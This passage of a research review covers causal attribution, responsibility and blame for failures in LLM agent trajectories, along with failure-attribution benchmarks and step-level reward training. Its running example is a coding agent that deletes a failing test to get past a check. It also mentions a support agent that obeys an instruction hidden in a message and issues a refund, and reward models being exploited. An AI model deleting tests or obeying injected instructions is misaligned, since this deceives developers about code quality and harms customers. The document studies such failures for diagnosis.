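The deletion is not a but-for cause, because if *D* were 0, the command would have removed the test. But the command actually removed nothing, so the definition allows *R* to stay at 0. With *D* = 0 and *R* = 0, the test survives, so the deletion is an actual cause. Running the command is not an actual cause, because if *C* were 0, the test would still be gone, whichever other variables kept their actual values.

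In the shop with two wrong multiplications, neither oversight is a cause by itself, but the two together are, and each is "part of a cause". In a similar example from Halpern, one company dumps 100 kg of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 50 kg, they are a cause only together. If it takes 80 kg, the first company is the only cause, although the law would typically treat the second as a contributing cause.

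Halpern sees no convincing way to argue that any definition, including his own, is the right one. He thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

### Responsibility and blame

An actual cause may be decisive or one of many. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. Anything that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote for the winner became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those six voters has a responsibility of 1.

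The degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, as the 6–5 vote shows. In the shop with two wrong multiplications, each oversight has a responsibility of 1/2, because correcting it would change the result only if the agent also corrected the other.

Responsibility depends on what actually happened, including things the agent could not have known. Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for the responsibility an agent could have expected before it acted:

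blame = the sum, over all situations the agent considered possible, of probability × responsibility

They illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have it, each has a blame of 1/10. Similarly, suppose a coding agent checks whether a folder is in use, estimates a 2% chance that another program needs it, and deletes it. If the deletion makes that program crash, the agent's responsibility is 1 but its blame is 0.02.

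How much blame someone gets depends on whose beliefs go into the calculation. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it endangers people with high blood pressure gets no blame if the calculation uses the doctor's own beliefs. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known, and use what a competent doctor would have believed instead. Chockler and Halpern also point out that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which matter to moral judgements.

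### What the model includes and what counts as normal

The verdict also depends on which variables the model contains. Without *R*, the model of the deleted test would contain only the deletion, the clean-up command and the missing test, and it would treat the deletion and the command alike, each as only part of a cause. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, concludes that to show that one act rather than another was the cause, a model needs a variable whose value depends on which act was the cause. In a murder trial, this might be the side where the bullet entered the body. For an agent, the record must therefore show what each command did, not only that the agent ran it.

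Adding variables to a causal model can create unwanted causes. In another of Halpern's examples, a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to Billy forgets to treat him. If the model includes the decisions of the other 99, their failure to treat Billy also counts as a cause of his illness. Most people would blame only his own doctor. The same would happen with a coding agent, since countless things it did not do would have prevented the failure.

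Halpern's solution is to rank imagined situations by how normal they are, and to count one as evidence of a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. It would have been more normal than what happened for Billy's own doctor to treat him, but not for a doctor unconnected to the case to step in.

People's judgements also depend on what is normal. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser (2008), participants read about a professor and an administrative assistant who each took a pen from a receptionist's desk, later leaving the receptionist without one. The rules allowed assistants, but not professors, to take pens. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), by Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, reports that when the story changed so that the professor broke no rule, participants were less inclined to say the professor had caused the problem and more inclined to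 say the assistant had.

*Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) explains how a ranking produces this result. We test whether the professor caused the problem by imagining that only the assistant took a pen, which breaks no rule, and test the assistant by imagining that only the professor took one, which does break a rule. The first situation is more normal, so the professor's act ranks higher as a cause.

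This gives the modeller a lot of power. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) admits that a modeller can make any claim about an actual cause false by choosing a suitable ranking. It suggests basing the ranking on psychological research and on standards such as laws and contracts. A developer's written instructions could serve the same purpose for an agent, but they would have to be specific. *Graded Causation and Defaults* notes that a norm such as "don't cause problems" doesn't help, because we can't tell who broke the norm without already knowing who caused the problem.

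"Normal" can mean usual or permitted, so *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) introduces a separate notion of norms. This is useful when an agent deletes failing tests every day, because the deletion would count as normal in a ranking based only on what usually happens.

### When one decision responds to another

Most of these examples involve separate acts, but an agent chooses each step in response to earlier ones. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) studied sequences of decisions by several agents who each had incomplete information.

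In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have seen the antidote in the wine and poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

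In another example, an assassin poisons the victim's water and would have done so later if it had not already been poisoned. Saving the victim requires changing both the poisoning and the later decision not to add poison. The but-for test therefore gives a strange cause of death that combines poisoning the water with later not poisoning it.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two requirements to avoid these results. First, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the imagined situation. Otherwise the action is a background condition, as the assassin's later decision is. Second, the cause and its background conditions must together be as small as possible. This rules out the bodyguard, because changing the assassin's choice alone would have saved the victim.

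The researchers then simulated a card game in which two agents play as a team against two opponents. They examined games that the agents did not win and searched for changes to the agents' moves that would have won them. In the six-round version, the agents make 12 moves. In most games, at least two moves that Halpern's definition counted as causes or parts of causes were ones that the first requirement would treat as background conditions. With the but-for test, there were at least three such moves.

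Correcting for both kinds of violation changed the agents' combined responsibility by up to 50–112%, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility. Because the researchers designed the requirements themselves, the simulations show how much the choice of definition can matter but don't establish which definition is right.

They also found a flaw in using 1/(*k* + 1) for agents that make several decisions. An assassin who would have tried again after failing has a responsibility of only 1/2, while one who would have given up after one attempt has 1. A coding agent that deleted the yen test at step 7, but would otherwise have deleted it at step 9, would likewise have a responsibility of only 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues' own measures remove this reduction by not counting an agent's own background conditions.

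Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible changes grows. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) developed a search method that approximates the degrees of responsibility. They found that when the random factors behind a run are unknown, a good approximation may be impossible even with unlimited computing power.

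### Running the agent again from the middle

In counterfactual replay, a developer changes one step of a recorded trajectory and runs the language-model agent from there to see whether the outcome changes. This doesn't require the equations that govern the agent, which nobody can write down.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, leaves everything before a chosen step unchanged, has the same model choose that step again, and lets the agent continue to the end. Repeating this many times shows how often the run still fails. Shah's motivating example is a customer-support agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a message and issues a refund. The agent makes the decision one step before it issues the refund, so the refund step only carries out that decision, even though it looks like the step at fault.

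The method has a complication, because the agent also makes all its later decisions again. Suppose the payments agent finds the right edit at step 5 in 40% of runs. After a wrong edit and a failed test, it goes back and repairs the code at step 7 in 20% of runs, and deletes the test in the rest. Its search at step 2 has no effect on either decision. If the agent chooses step 2 again, it also gets a new chance at steps 5 and 7, so it succeeds in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52% of runs. The search seems to matter as much as the edit:

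| Step that the agent chooses again | Success with new later choices | Success with the original randomness later |
|---|---|---|
| 2: search the code | 52% | 0% |
| 5: edit the function | 52% | 40% |
| 7: delete the test | 20% | 20% |
| 9: tidy the file | 0% | 0% |

Shah deals with this by selecting the last step at which choosing again still has a statistically clear effect. After this "point of commitment", the agent can no longer rescue the run. In the example, this is step 7, the agent's last chance to go back and repair the code. The rule correctly excludes the search, but it also excludes the wrong edit.

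### Keeping the later randomness fixed

A language model's choices are partly random, so another solution is to reuse the original run's random numbers for all later steps, as in the last column of the table. If the agent repeats the search, it then makes the same wrong edit and deletes the same test, so the search has no effect and step 5 now has the largest effect.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, compared the two approaches on a simulated four-step chain. Two of the steps have no effect on the outcome. Of the other two, one retrieves information and the other is a tool call that follows that information 90% of the time. Mahale proved that when later steps are chosen afresh, one of the useless steps has exactly the same measured effect as the decisive retrieval in every run, so more repetitions would not distinguish them.

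With the later randomness fixed, the useless steps have an effect of exactly zero. But the retrieval also has an effect of exactly zero in about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through the tool call cancel out. An effect of zero therefore does not prove that a step was harmless.

In all 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule selected the tool call, but with randomness held fixed, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of them. Mahale treats neither answer as a mistake. Shah's rule looks for the point of commitment, where the outcome became inevitable, while the other method looks for the step whose own action made the difference. The point of commitment may be more useful for stopping an agent before it is too late, but it can mislead someone who wants to correct the original mistake.

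Neither method can assess a step at which the agent always makes the same choice. If the agent deletes a failing test every time, having it choose again at step 7 changes nothing, and the measured effect is zero. Mahale calls this result "the absence of a measurement". This kind of replay therefore cannot detect the most consistent bad habits.

*CausalFlow* (2026) instead replaces a step with an alternative and reruns the later steps to see whether the attempt succeeds. This can reveal the effect of a habit if someone or something supplies a good alternative. Replaying real actions can be dangerous, since an agent might issue a second refund. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and leave out real ones with side effects.

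### Dividing responsibility between joint errors

Changing one step at a time does not divide responsibility among errors that combine to cause a failure. Shah uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a total among the members of a group. The procedure starts with a run in which the agent makes every choice again, then restores the recorded choices one at a time in a random order. A step's Shapley value is the amount by which restoring its recorded choice raises the chance of failure, averaged over all orders.

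In Shah's test, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, each with a probability of 0.3. If the agent chooses both steps again, the chance of failure is 0.3<sup>2</sup> = 0.09. Restoring one of the recorded errors raises it to 0.3, and restoring both raises it to 1. Each error adds 0.21 if it is restored first and 0.70 if it is restored second, an average of 0.455. The two averages add up to 0.91, the full increase in the chance of failure.

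Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps, and about 0 for an irrelevant third step. Measuring each step separately, by having the agent choose again from that step, would exaggerate the total. Choosing again at the first error lowers the chance of failure by 0.91, because the agent then also chooses the second step again. Choosing again at the second error lowers it by 0.70, which brings the sum to 1.61.

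Shapley values take a lot of computation. Twelve steps have 4,096 possible combinations of recorded and new choices, so Shah's program samples the orders. If a developer only wants to know what to fix, searching for the smallest set of changes that prevents the failure can take less computation. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) tested both methods on simulated payment systems with planted faults. Both identified the faults even when there were two and either alone was enough to cause a loss. Repairing one at a time found nothing in that case. The search needed an average of 2.3 replays per case, and the Shapley method needed 280.

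### A cause of failure is not the same as a breach

A step can cause a loss without being a mistake. In one of Sharma's cases, a customer had paid for a $24.99 order, but the message confirming the payment never reached the payment processor. The agent checked for the payment, did not find it and escalated the case, which cost the merchant $28. Under a test that could change only the agent's actions, the agent should have shipped the goods at the start. Shipping them would have prevented the loss, but the agent had no evidence at the time that the customer had paid.

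When Sharma allowed the test to repair messages as well, it attributed the whole loss to two faulty messages, at $14 each. Repairing either one would have been enough. In all the cases where Sharma had planted only message faults, the test limited to the agent's actions attributed the losses to the agent, for a total of $114,383. The agents were simple programs with fixed rules, not language models, but the problem arises because a test that can change only the agent's steps can find fault only with the agent.

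An agent can also break a rule without causing a loss. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) therefore divides the verdict on an AI agent into four parts, based on the law of negligence: duty (which obligations applied), breach (whether the agent violated them), causation (whether the violation made a difference), and harm (how much damage resulted). It uses Halpern's 2015 definition of causation. It also treats a missing required message as a possible cause, so it could cover a coding agent's failure to mention that it had deleted a test.

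In the payments example, the wrong edit at step 5 left the bug in place and so caused the overcharging, but it may have been an honest mistake that broke no rule. The forbidden act was deleting the test at step 7, yet putting the test back would not have lowered the price for any customer. Step 7 was a missed opportunity to prevent the overcharging only if we imagine the agent using that step to repair the code instead.

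If the agent had made the right edit at step 5 and then deleted the yen test anyway, customers would have paid the right price. Judged by the price alone, no step would be at fault, but the developer would still have lost the test that could catch the same bug in future.

The developer could instead ask what caused the test to disappear. The deletion at step 7 is a cause, but so is the wrong edit at step 5, because the agent would have had no reason to delete a passing test. An agent penalised for the wrong edit might make fewer such edits and so delete fewer tests, without learning that it must not delete a failing test.

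## How accurately can people and models find the faulty step?

Replaying an agent's steps takes many runs and can be dangerous. It would be easier to have a person or a language model read the record of a failed attempt and name the step at fault, a task known as failure attribution. People are slow at this and often disagree. Language models were very poor at it in 2025 and have since improved a lot, but they still miss the labelled step at least about half the time.

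### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failed attempts at questions that require web searches and other tools. In each attempt, several language-model agents took turns working on the question. The short attempts have at most ten steps, and the longest has 130.

Each trajectory has a label for the responsible agent and one for the decisive error. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, assuming the agents acted correctly from then on. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one gets the label. In the payments example, the decisive error is the wrong edit at step 5, not the deletion of the test at step 7, even if the deletion was what the developer minded most.

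Three experts produced the labels by reading the records, which took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per trajectory. Sometimes they had to visit the same websites as an agent to check whether a fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to find the errors in three ways:

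- **All at once:** the model reads the whole record and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the record contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

Reading everything at once was the best way to find the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, but it was no better than guessing at finding the step. Going step by step found the decisive error most often, in just 14.2% of cases on average. On trajectories of more than 90 steps, all three methods were close to 0%. Simply choosing the longest step would have worked better than any of them, since this finds the decisive error 16–20% of the time, according to Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*

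Unreliable verdicts can still be useful when combined. On the long trajectories, which all came from the same system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first.

Newer models are much better at finding the faulty step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on part of the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on short trajectories, finding the step in 33 of 63 (52%), and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on long ones, finding it in 11 of 28 (39%). With so few trajectories, a difference of a few points between two models means little. Finding the agent at fault remains easier than finding the step. On the long trajectories, Claude Opus 5 named the right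 agent 82% of the time but the right step only 36%.

Later benchmarks are larger or harder. Who&When Pro has about 12,000 failed trajectories, and LongRCA Bench focuses on long tasks. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes LongRCA Bench as another extension of this work.

### What the record leaves out

Some of the difficulty comes from missing information. The Who&When records contain what each agent wrote, but not the instructions and messages it received. If an agent searches for the wrong date, a reader may be unable to tell whether it misread the date or received the wrong one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that a developer could not reliably assign the fault from these records in at least 21% of the benchmark's failures.

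Another benchmark, TraceElephant, uses 220 failed trajectories with complete inputs. Using tools to look up individual steps, GPT-4o found the faulty step in 30% of the complete records. When it could see only the agents' outputs, it found the step in 17%. In a further test, it could also rerun the system from up to three suspected steps and see what happened, which raised its accuracy to 33%.

### Information that models don't use in their answers

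A model may give a wrong answer even when it has the information to give a right one. Zheng and colleagues looked for such information in the activations of seven small models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it reads a trajectory. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a step's activations into a score, to score decisive errors high and other steps low. On a new trajectory, the probe picks the step with the highest score.

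The probes were far more accurate than the small models' own answers, even with the best of three prompting methods for each model:

| Method | Short trajectories | Long trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Small models' own answers | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probes of the small models | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Best large model's own answer | 52% | 39% |

Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". But the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on labelled failures, while the models answered without seeing any. In the short trajectories, for example, the decisive error is typically around the fourth of nine steps. A probe that learned this pattern would beat chance even if the model had not recognised the error.

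A second experiment provides better evidence that the models had some of the information. Attention heads are parts of a model that control which earlier text it draws on. Zheng and colleagues found the heads that most often focused on the faulty step and used them to adjust the heads with the most influence on the answer. One 7-billion-parameter model then found the decisive error in 30% of short trajectories, up from 14% with the best prompt. On long ones, it improved from 7% to 11%. The researchers needed labelled examples to choose the heads, but not to apply the method to new trajectories.

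### When the symptoms look worse than the error

Early errors can be hard to spot. Chen and colleagues divided the trajectories into thirds according to when the faulty step occurred. For Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, GPT-4o found 52% of the faulty steps in the last third but only 8% of those in the first.

One possible reason is what Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call downstream contamination. After an error, later steps start from a bad situation and may contain failed commands, contradictions and repeated attempts to recover. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. The click looks ordinary but the attempts to recover look like mistakes, so a method that scores each step separately will tend to pick one of the later steps.

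Their method, SOAP, is meant to correct for this. It first runs an open language model on a collection of failed trajectories whose faulty steps are unknown. Most steps in a failed attempt are ordinary, so the recurring patterns in the model's activations mostly reflect ordinary steps. SOAP selects a group of these patterns and gives a high score to any step that matches them poorly.

It then passes evidence back to earlier steps. The model's attention shows how much each later step *t* draws on an earlier step *i*, which gives a weight *w<sub>i,t</sub>*. If *S<sub>i</sub>* is the first score of step *i*, the new score is:

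new score = *S<sub>i</sub>* + *γ* × *B<sub>i</sub>*, where *B<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*t*>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i,t</sub>* *S<sub>t</sub>* / Σ<sub>*t*>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i,t</sub>*

*B<sub>i</sub>* is the average score of the later steps that draw on step *i*, and *γ* sets how much that average counts. *B<sub>i</sub>* is an average, so an early step does not score higher just because many steps follow it.

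Suppose that in the payments example the wrong edit at step 5 has a first score of 4 and the deletion at step 7 has one of 5. The steps that draw on the edit, including the deletion, have an average score of 3.5. The steps that draw on the deletion are routine and average 1. With *γ* = 0.6, the edit's score rises to 4 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 6.1 and the deletion's to 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.6, so SOAP would now choose the edit.

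That answer is right if the developer wants to know where the failure began. But if the developer objected to the deletion, SOAP assigns fault to the honest mistake that led to it instead of to the forbidden act itself.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on half of Who&When (63 short and 29 long trajectories) and averaged the results over three random splits of the data. With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the decisive error in 47.6% of the short trajectories and 34.5% of the long ones. The best competing method using the same model found it in 39.7% and 21.8%. With the larger GPT-5, that competing method scored higher than SOAP on the short trajectories, at 49.2%, but only 16.1% on the long ones.

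Passing evidence back accounts for only part of SOAP's success. It raised accuracy on the short trajectories from 39.2% to 47.6%, whereas a simple preference for earlier steps raised it only to 40.7%. On the long trajectories, where one would expect more contamination, the gain was about one percentage point, equivalent to less than one trajectory in the test set. With a different 8-billion-parameter model, the best setting for the long trajectories passed no evidence back.

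SOAP also uses some step labels. The researchers used labels on another fifth of the trajectories, about 25 short and 12 long ones, to choose *γ*, the group of patterns, and other settings. On one set of trajectories from TraceElephant, changing a single setting lowered accuracy to 15.9%, below the 21.0% SOAP achieved without passing evidence back.

A developer may not need to be pointed to a single faulty step. SOAP's three highest-scoring steps included the decisive error in 75% of the short trajectories. On the long ones, its top five included the error 51% of the time, and a developer would have five steps to check instead of about fifty.

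### Is there one right answer?

All these scores measure agreement with a label that people chose, and other people might have chosen differently. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently annotate 289 failed trajectories for a benchmark called MP-Bench. Each expert decided whether each step had contributed to the failure and, if so, explained why and what the agent should have done instead.

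All three experts agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two agreed on another 27.8%, and just one marked the remaining 56.1%. Some of this disagreement was about what the agents should have been trying to do. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web before writing code, while another would accept starting with the code.

The annotators of TraceElephant agreed more. Before they discussed any cases, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

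These figures are not directly comparable, because the annotators had different tasks. Suppose three people annotate the payments trajectory. The first marks only step 5, the second marks steps 5 and 7, and the third marks steps 5 and 12. Of the three steps marked by anyone, only one, or 33%, was marked by all three people. But if each had been asked for only the earliest error, they would all have chosen step 5. The low figure for MP-Bench therefore shows that experts differ on which steps contributed to a failure, but they may agree more often on where it began.

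The TraceElephant annotators had to name exactly one faulty step. They chose the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, taking into account which agent was supposed to catch mistakes. If one agent invents a fact and the agent responsible for checking facts misses it, the fault lies with the checking agent's step. A rule like this helps annotators agree, but the step they choose may not be the one a developer would want to correct.

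Different rules can also produce different labels for the same trajectory. The decisive error in the payments example is the wrong edit at step 5 under the Who&When definition, but it could be step 7 under the TraceElephant rule, because the agent could have repaired the code after the test failed at step 6. A model that answered "step 7" could therefore be marked right on TraceElephant and wrong on Who&When.

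For MP-Bench, In and colleagues scored models on how well they ranked the steps, rather than on whether they found one correct step. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how many runs marked them as faulty, and compared this with a ranking by how many experts marked them. On their measure, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and gives most weight to the top, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the trajectories from Magentic-One, and a random ranking scored 0.13. Combining one run each of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B raised the score to 0.50.

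In and colleagues conclude that models did poorly on earlier benchmarks because the benchmarks assumed a single right answer, not because the models lacked ability. This can't be the whole explanation, since newer models have done much better on Who&When, which uses single labels. But when a benchmark accepts only one answer, a model can lose points for a different answer that an expert would accept.

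### Judging a diagnosis by whether the repair works

Another way to judge a diagnosis is to act on it and see whether the agent succeeds. Canale and Soulis do this in ReplayRCA, using a simulated back office of an online retailer. A model reads the record of a failed attempt, chooses one step and proposes one replacement action. Five times, the program restores the situation just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue by itself.

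Since the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway, the program also runs a placebo. It restores the same situation, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue, again five times. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The agents succeeded in 28% of the placebo reruns, in which the program picked a step at random and changed nothing. Without the subtraction, a useless diagnosis would have got credit for those successes.

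Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures, some of the models newer than those Zheng and colleagues used. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 63. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36.1, though the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired, and some of these may have involved several independent mistakes.

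A model can agree with the majority about the faulty step and still be worse than others at repairing it. If Canale and Soulis had treated the step the other models chose most often as the right answer, GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first instead of eighth. They also cite research in which always naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time on existing benchmarks. But when the repair had to work, making GPT-6.1 Sol change the last step lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1.

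Explaining a failure is also different from preventing one. In another experiment, models watched an attempt as it happened, without knowing whether it would fail, and could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund, before the agent carried it out. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 30.6 on this task. It often intervened early by making the agent read a document or an order, and the agent could still make its mistake afterwards. For the other three models tested in both roles, the difference between the two scores was not significant.

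*CausalFlow* also tests repairs, but without a placebo. Its program proposes up to three replacements for each step and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) in mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing. On the search and browsing tasks, it used a language model to predict whether the repaired attempt would succeed instead of rerunning it. In a manual check of 30 repairs from each of those two sets, 91% and 86% were valid.

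The program could also see the correct answer when it proposed repairs, though it was told not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate on the web-search questions by 21 percentage points, and the rate in the main experiment was only 21.9%. Many of those repairs may have worked because they supplied the answer, whether or not the original step was at fault. On the programming tasks, where the program could run tests, removing the answer did not lower the rate.

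Repairs can also supply training labels. Canale and Soulis describe AgenTracer, a model trained to locate faults. Its training labels come from replaying failures with changed steps and from planting faults on purpose. A planted fault has a known location, though it may be easier to recognise than a mistake an agent would make by itself. Chen and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce the published results of AgenTracer and three other methods, none of which had runnable code available.

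An effective repair shows that changing a step can rescue the attempt, but not that the original step was wrong. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that fails to read a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy would work, as would correcting the refund, and either repair counts as a success under their score. In the payments example, a model could replace the harmless tidying at step 9 with the right edit to the function. Yen customers would then pay the right price, so the repair would count as a success even though the agent had done nothing wrong at step 9.

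A step may be faulty even if correcting it doesn't prevent the failure, because the agent may repeat the mistake later or a second error may cause the failure.

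## How much does marking the faulty step improve training?

Models usually improve more when training marks individual steps than when it uses only final results. The advantage ranges from about one percentage point in some mathematics experiments to more than ten in some agent experiments. But these studies mainly measure how often the trained model succeeds, which is only indirect evidence that a mark narrows what the model learns to avoid.

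### A model that scores steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had people label each step of a language model's solutions to difficult mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. They then trained a process reward model to predict these labels.

To test the reward model, the researchers generated many solutions to each problem. The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and each solution's score was the product of these probabilities. The researchers then checked whether the highest-scoring solution had the right answer.

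"Let's Verify Step by Step" collected 1,085,590 step labels and used about 800,000 of them, covering 75,000 solutions. The solutions were mostly ones that had wrong answers but looked convincing to the current reward model, since these were the most informative. Only 14% of the solutions reached a correct answer, but 73% of the labelled steps were correct, so a single label on each wrong solution would have counted against many correct steps.

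The best process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems and clearly beat a model trained on final answers. However, the two models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions. To save money, they used their large reward model instead of people to label the solutions. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

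This experiment tested how well a reward model chooses among finished solutions. The researchers deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result does not show what that model would learn to avoid.

### Why annotators stop at the first error

Most of Lightman and colleagues' annotators stopped at the first wrong step. Stopping there simplified the comparison with outcome supervision, because the step labels added only the location of the first error. It also kept costs down, since anyone who judges a solution without knowing the answer has to look for its first mistake anyway.

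Another reason is that "correct" becomes ambiguous after an error. If a solution adds two numbers wrongly and then doubles the wrong sum, the doubling is valid arithmetic but leads to a wrong result. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows the same convention for this reason.

The convention of stopping at the first error suits agents less well. In the payments example, an annotator would stop at the wrong edit in step 5 and never mark the deletion in step 7. Agents can also recover from mistakes, and *BranPO* (2026) gives an example of one correcting itself partway through a task. An annotator who stops at the first error gives no credit for the recovery.

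### Cheaper labels

A common substitute for human labels is to let a model continue from a step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. This measures the chance of later success, not whether the step is correct. In the earlier replay example, the payments agent still succeeded in 20% of runs after its wrong edit, so the edit would score 0.2 instead of zero. A correct step can also score low if the model continues badly from it. Duan and colleagues note that such labels depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations and often miss the first error.

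Developers now often ask a strong language model to find the first error. Duan and colleagues reduce the labelling cost by training a reward model that makes several predictions for each step, and requesting labels only when those predictions disagree or have low confidence. In a test with 100,000 solutions, this method matched the result of labelling every solution and halved the labelling cost.

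They also estimated how much text other methods had to generate for their labels. The scores below are from ProcessBench, the test of finding first errors described earlier:

| Source of step labels | Tokens generated | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People (Lightman and colleagues' data) | none | 57.5 |
| Continuations checked by a model | over 17 billion | 73.5 |
| A model with several prompts | over 4 billion | 74.3 |
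| A model, for uncertain solutions only | about 1 billion | 75.0 |

The table shows that good results in mathematics no longer require human labels. It does not prove that models label better than people, because the reward models differ in more than their labels.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor known answers. They insert a "correct" or "incorrect" mark after each step and calculate the probability a language model assigns to the marks. Suppose a solution has four steps, and the model gives the mark "correct" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, each conditional on the earlier steps being correct. The probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The other possibilities, including no error, each have a probability between 0.09 and 0.18.

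The method scores several solutions together, so the marks on one serve as examples for the next. It trains a reward model to find the positions with the highest joint score. The method found first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model did when it scored each solution separately.

Gadetsky and colleagues also used their reward model in reinforcement learning. Models trained with it exploited flaws in the reward scores less often than models whose reward model had learned from correct labels. More accurate labels therefore do not guarantee better training. But a method without labels depends on what the language model already treats as a mistake. Such a method may detect bad arithmetic, but it cannot learn that a particular developer objects to an agent tidying files.

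### Correcting the first mistake

A mark can also show where to insert a correction. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied failed attempts at difficult mathematics problems and found that more than 60% of first mistakes came after the 50th step. Penalising every step of an attempt whose first mistake comes that late would discourage at least 50 sound steps.

Their training procedure has five stages:

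1. The model compares its failed attempt with a reference solution and identifies the first wrong step.
2. It writes a replacement for that step, usually of fewer than 200 tokens. A full attempt averages nearly 7,000.
3. It continues from the replacement 32 times, and the researchers keep the replacement if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.
4. The researchers train the model to imitate the sound steps and the replacement, but not the continuation.
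5. They then train it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

To see how much the replacements helped, Yang and colleagues took 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times each. They let it continue its failed attempts from different points:

| Starting point | Correct continuations | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| After the wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.073% | 31 |
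| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| After a replacement written with it | 1.56% | 80 |

Returning to the point just before the mistake hardly helped. On problems this hard, the model needs information about what to do instead, which the location of the error does not provide.

After all five stages, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems rose from 11.7% to 25.6%. Most of this gain came from reinforcement learning, which alone reached 23.5%. The average score over the four test sets was 25.1 before training, 32.0 with reinforcement learning alone, and 34.9 with the corrections added.

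Yang and colleagues also had the model rewrite whole solutions with the help of the reference, then trained it on these rewrites before reinforcement learning. The average was only 28.7, which suggests that changing one step works better than replacing the whole solution. But the short corrections also kept the training text closer to what the model would normally write, which may explain part of the difference.

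### Partial credit for the sound part

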